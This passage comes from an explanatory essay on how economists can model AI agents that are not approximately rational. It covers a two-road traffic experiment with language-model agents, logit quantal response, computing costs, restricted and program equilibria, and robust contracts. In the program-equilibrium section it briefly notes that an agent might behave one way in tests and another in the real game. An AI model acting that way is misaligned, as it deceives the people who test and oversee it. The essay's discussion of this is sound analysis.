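minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, and nobody can gain by switching.

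The researchers first tested groups of 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, about 96% of the agents ended up on the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes.

An agent that expects the others to rush to the emptier road has reason to avoid it, and 89% of the agents' explanations in one run mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. But the rush never happened, and with 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. The agents stayed stuck for all 100 rounds, even though each prompt listed the agent's own trips over the previous five days.

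Other models made the same mistake to different degrees. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched on averaged 70 to 75 minutes when given the warning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

Groups of 20 people who received the same warning did much better, with trips averaging 62 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then put 240 people into 24 groups that also contained GPT-5.4 mini agents. In groups of five people and 15 agents, the share of people who took the emptier road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. People's trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80.

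By the end, experience had brought the people in these groups close to a best response, but it had not corrected the agents' behaviour, and the groups were still far from equilibrium. With all 15 agents on one road and all five people on the other, an agent could cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44 by switching.

Even the people who adapted misjudged how many players were AI. They knew only that some were. At the end, they estimated on average that AI agents made up 63% of the group when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%. They could adapt just by learning which road was faster, because the agents hardly changed their behaviour. If a model update made the agents start switching roads, people would have to learn again.

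## What can modellers assume when approximate rationality fails?

An economist who assumed approximate rationality would not have predicted that GPT-5.4 mini agents would keep crowding onto one of two identical roads. Economists who expect failures like this can replace the assumption in several ways, which lead to very different forecasts even in a simple game like the prisoner's dilemma.

### Mistakes that are rarer when they cost more

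McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed an equilibrium in which players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. In the usual version, called logit, player $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P_i(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda U_i(b)}}$$

where $U_i(a)$ is the action's expected payoff, given how often the other players really choose each of theirs. The parameter $\lambda$ measures precision. Players choose at random when it is zero, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium as it grows.

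Take a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the opponent cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $3q$ on average and defecting earns $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$, which is $1 + q$ more. If both players are equally precise, they both cooperate with the probability that solves

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda(1+q)}}$$

The predicted cooperation rate is about 23% when $\lambda = 1$ and 4% when $\lambda = 3$, whereas the Nash equilibrium prediction is zero. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates of $\lambda$ between 4 and 16 for people when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The payoffs here run from 0 to 5, so the equivalent range is 0.8 to 3.2, and predicted cooperation falls from 27% to 3.5% across it. People cooperate in 10–20% of final rounds, which is within the predicted range.

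Because defecting always earns more points, $q$ can never exceed one half. The same limit applies in the final round of a repeated game, whatever a player expects its opponent to do. Three Claude models cooperated in more than half of their final rounds, so logit noise around maximising their own points cannot explain their behaviour. It cannot explain the crowded road either, because a logit player takes the slower road less than half the time and about 96% of the agents ended up on it. Players in a quantal response equilibrium also judge correctly how often others choose each action, whereas those agents expected a rush on the other road that did not happen. Level-k reasoning fits them better because it does not require correct expectations.

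Noise can also push behaviour in a particular direction. In the earlier game of Top, Bottom, Left and Right, the row player wins 300 at Top-Left and 100 at Bottom-Right. In the Nash equilibrium, row players choose Top half the time and column players choose Left a quarter of the time. In the logit equilibrium with $\lambda = 1$ per 100 points, 66% of row players choose Top and 42% of column players choose Left, because the larger prize attracts imprecise row players.

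Some modellers change the payoffs instead of adding noise. *AI Plays?* (Tang and Xu, 2025) assumes that a player maximises $\delta U + (1-\delta)D$, where $U$ is its true utility, $D$ is a "distortion" such as guilt or anger, and $\delta$ is its degree of rationality. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and $D$ is a loss of 1 for defecting. If $\delta$ is below one half, cooperating is then best whatever the opponent does. This approach can explain majority cooperation, but the modeller is free to choose $D$, and a distortion fitted under one set of rules may be useless under another.

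### How much a noise parameter can explain

Researchers usually estimate $\lambda$ by finding the value that makes the observed choices most likely. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a language model guessed which of two boxes a coloured ball came from. Its choices followed a logit curve and became more random at a higher temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that a fitted $\lambda$ mixes the model's preferences with its provider's settings. The estimate also depends on the payoff units, since multiplying every payoff by ten divides the fitted $\lambda$ by ten if behaviour stays the same.

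The logit model also seems to fit AI agents much worse than people. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in twelve games that people had played in an earlier study. On a measure where zero is a perfect fit, the average misfit was 0.243 for pairs of AI models and 0.009 for people. This means the fitted equilibrium gave the observed outcomes roughly 22% too little probability for the AI pairs and 1% too little for people.

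Zhao and colleagues' own version allows players' choices to be correlated, but it reduces the misfit for AI pairs by only 3%. In a game with two actions per player, it also uses four free parameters to fit only three independent frequencies. Zhao and colleagues judged both models on the data used to fit them, so the comparison doesn't show which would better predict a new game.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a modeller who can freely choose the distribution of errors can reproduce any pattern of play in which every action sometimes occurs, so even a perfect fit can be weak evidence for the model. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate 57% of the time, and defecting therefore pays 1.57 more than cooperating. If each player overestimates the payoff from cooperating by 2 in 57% of cases and underestimates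 it by 2.65 in the rest, the errors average zero and each cooperates exactly 57% of the time. The limit of one half therefore depends on the logit assumption that errors are independent and have the same distribution for every action.

Haile and colleagues recommend testing the theory across related games while restricting how the errors can change. The four versions of the prisoner's dilemma in Affonso's study would suit this test. If $\lambda$ stays at 1, cooperation should fall from 27% to 23%, 20% and 18% as the payoff to a lone defector rises from 4 points to 5, 6 and 7. A model that cooperated equally often in all four versions would contradict the theory, even if a different value of $\lambda$ could fit each version.

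### Charging players for thinking

The effort of working out the best choice can outweigh the benefit. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes a player who sees a number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns \$2, a wrong one costs \$1,000, and declining to answer earns \$1. Standard theory predicts a correct answer however long the number is, but a player should decline if the calculation costs them more than \$1.

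In their framework, players choose programs to play the game for them, and subtract the cost of running a program from what it earns. Small costs can completely change the prediction. Suppose players repeat a prisoner's dilemma for $N$ rounds. Both get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to defect only in the last round. This gains 2 points, but the player has to keep count of the rounds. If payoffs shrink by a factor $\delta$ each round, with $\delta$ between 0.5 and 1, and the game lasts more than two rounds, tit-for-tat on both sides is an equilibrium whenever the memory needed for counting costs at least

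$$2\delta^N$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, that is about 0.70 points in a 10-round game but only 0.01 in a 50-round game.

Halpern and Pass suggest showing players how many rounds remain, to test whether the effort of counting rounds explains their behaviour. Teo's experiments with a common pot came close to such a test, because the prompt marked the final round. The largest Qwen model still contributed its usual amount in that round, so the effort of counting can't explain why it kept contributing.

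Costs can also justify epsilon-equilibrium, since keeping the old strategy is exactly optimal if changing it costs slightly more than $\varepsilon$. But Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a high enough switching cost can "explain" any strategy. Modellers of AI agents can partly avoid this problem by measuring computing costs directly, in time or dollars. They would still need evidence that the agent takes those costs into account, since its owner usually bears them.

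An older approach limits players' computing power instead of reducing their payoffs for using it. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players restricted to sufficiently simple machines can cooperate in equilibrium in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, though their strategies are complicated.

Much research on AI alignment also treats bounded rationality as a limit on computing power. In its research agenda, AISI asks whether other forms of bounded rationality would predict meaningfully different behaviour from powerful AI, including in debates that developers might use to check AI systems' claims. The prisoner's dilemma shows that the form can matter. If players' choices are subject to logit noise, they sometimes cooperate in a one-shot game, but they cooperate in at most half of the final rounds of repeated games. If players instead prefer to avoid the effort of counting rounds, they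 defect in a one-shot game, where there is nothing to count, but can keep cooperating through the last round of a long repeated game.

### Limited agents and missing equilibria

A game may have no equilibrium when players' strategies are limited or carry penalties. Suppose randomising in rock-paper-scissors carries a slightly larger penalty than always making the same move. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before penalties and has a smaller penalty, so neither player will randomise. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one can gain by changing. Halpern and Pass prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an equilibrium exists if randomising carries no extra penalty.

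In *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, Bowling and Veloso (2004) asked when equilibria still exist under such limits. They define a restricted equilibrium as one in which no player can gain by switching to another strategy it can carry out. Suppose a fault makes one player in rock-paper-scissors show paper exactly half the time, but lets it divide the other half freely between rock and scissors. In the restricted equilibrium, this player shows rock a third of the time and scissors a sixth. Its opponent shows paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds, and wins an average of 1/6 of a point per round. Neither player can improve on this, although it is far from the Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

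Bowling and Veloso prove that games with a single situation have a restricted equilibrium if players can also use any mixture of the strategies available to them. Mixing doesn't guarantee an equilibrium when play moves between situations and an agent must behave the same way in all of them. In their counterexample, one player's action largely determines which of two situations comes next, and that player must use the same probabilities in both. The player always does better with a fixed action than with a mixture, but no pair of fixed actions is stable. An equilibrium does exist if agents discount future rewards and can adjust their mixture separately in each situation.

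Q-learning, the method in Calvano and colleagues' pricing simulations, trains simple AI agents to take a fixed action in each situation. Two such agents playing a game like rock-paper-scissors have no equilibrium to settle into. An economist can still study how their behaviour cycles or its average over time, but should not forecast a stable outcome.

### Agents that read each other's code

Nash equilibrium can be the wrong concept even when every agent is perfectly rational. If AI agents can read each other's code before they act, changing one agent's code may change what the others do, so an economist can't hold the others' actions fixed, as Nash equilibrium requires. Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004) therefore treats the choice of a program as the player's move. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one, given that the other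 player's program would read it before acting.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots earn 3 points each, and a player who replaced one with any other program would earn at most 1. But even a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two DupocBots will both find such a proof if the limit is high enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

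The drawback is that program equilibrium gives weak predictions. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains, program equilibria can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the modeller needs some other reason to choose between them.

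The prediction also depends on what agents can see of each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, program equilibria without randomisation lead to the same outcomes as ordinary Nash equilibria. An agent that rivals can test but not inspect could meet this condition, because it might behave one way in tests and another in the real game.

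Reading code reliably is hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, but analysing the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may be better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate throughout ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, was right 84–88% of the time, and did almost as well when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

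Suppose an opponent reads a program and cooperates only when it judges that the program will cooperate. A cooperative program then does better than a defecting one if the opponent's judgement is right more than about 71% of the time, the same threshold as for players who expect an opponent to match their choice. The score of o4-mini is comfortably higher, but people playing for money would have a reason to write programs that mislead it.

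### Rules that work for many kinds of behaviour

A designer of market rules can look for rules that work across a wide range of behaviour, and so may not need to predict behaviour exactly. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders don't need correct beliefs about one another, though they do have to recognise that it is best to bid what the item is worth to them. An enforced spending limit works even if the agents it applies to don't recognise which strategy is best.

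AISI's agenda points to research on robust mechanism design, which looks for rules that don't rely on detailed assumptions about the participants. An example shows the logic of Carroll's result on linear contracts, which the agenda also cites. Suppose a principal knows of one action an agent can take, which produces 100 and costs the agent 25, but the agent may have other options. If the principal pays the agent half of what it produces, the known action leaves the agent with a net gain of 25. A rational agent will choose another action only if that also leaves it with at least 25. Its pay must then be at least 25, and because the principal keeps the other half, the principal also gets at least 25.

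This guarantee depends on the agent pursuing its own net gain, but not on knowledge of the agent's other options. Small mistakes do limited damage. If the agent overlooks gains of up to 5, the principal is still guaranteed 20.

The principal also learns little about what will actually happen. If the agent takes the known option, the principal gets 50, twice the guaranteed amount. A designer who protects against unlikely worst cases may also have to accept rules that perform worse when agents behave well.

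### Running the actual models

An economist can also put the AI agents themselves in a simulated copy of the market and record what they do, instead of relying on a theory of their behaviour. Hadfield and Koh point out that such experiments cost less than experiments with people, can run at a larger scale, and can use stakes that mirror those in real markets. To study a rule change, such as a new tax, the economist can make the change in the simulation and run the agents again.

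Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi K2 write programs for two repeated games under three sets of instructions: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to use deception where it helped. They measured how each type performed against the others, then calculated what would happen if types with above-average payoffs became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population made up entirely of cooperative agents or entirely of deceptive agents was stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

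Since the same model and instructions led to different results in the two games, a simulation of one market may predict behaviour in another poorly. Cooperation also changed greatly between model generations in Affonso's tests, which suggests that a new model can make old results useless. Simulating human-AI combinations is even harder, because it requires either real participants or a reliable model of how people use AI. Researchers who want to know why a price rose in a simulation also have to run further tests.

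| Assumption | Data needed | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Costlier mistakes are rarer | Choices in several related games | Moderate changes in payoffs |
| Agents pursue a different goal | Evidence of the goal from other settings | Persistent cooperation or bias |
| Thinking is costly | Measured computing costs | Agents built to save time or money |
| Agents can use only some strategies | Details of what each agent can do | Simple or rule-bound software |
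| Agents read each other's code | What each agent can observe and verify | Published programs that owners can't secretly change |
| Behaviour stays within broad limits | Limits on mistakes and possible harm | Designing contracts, auctions and safeguards |
| Agents act as they do in simulations | Tests of current models with real prompts | Short-term forecasts for known agents |
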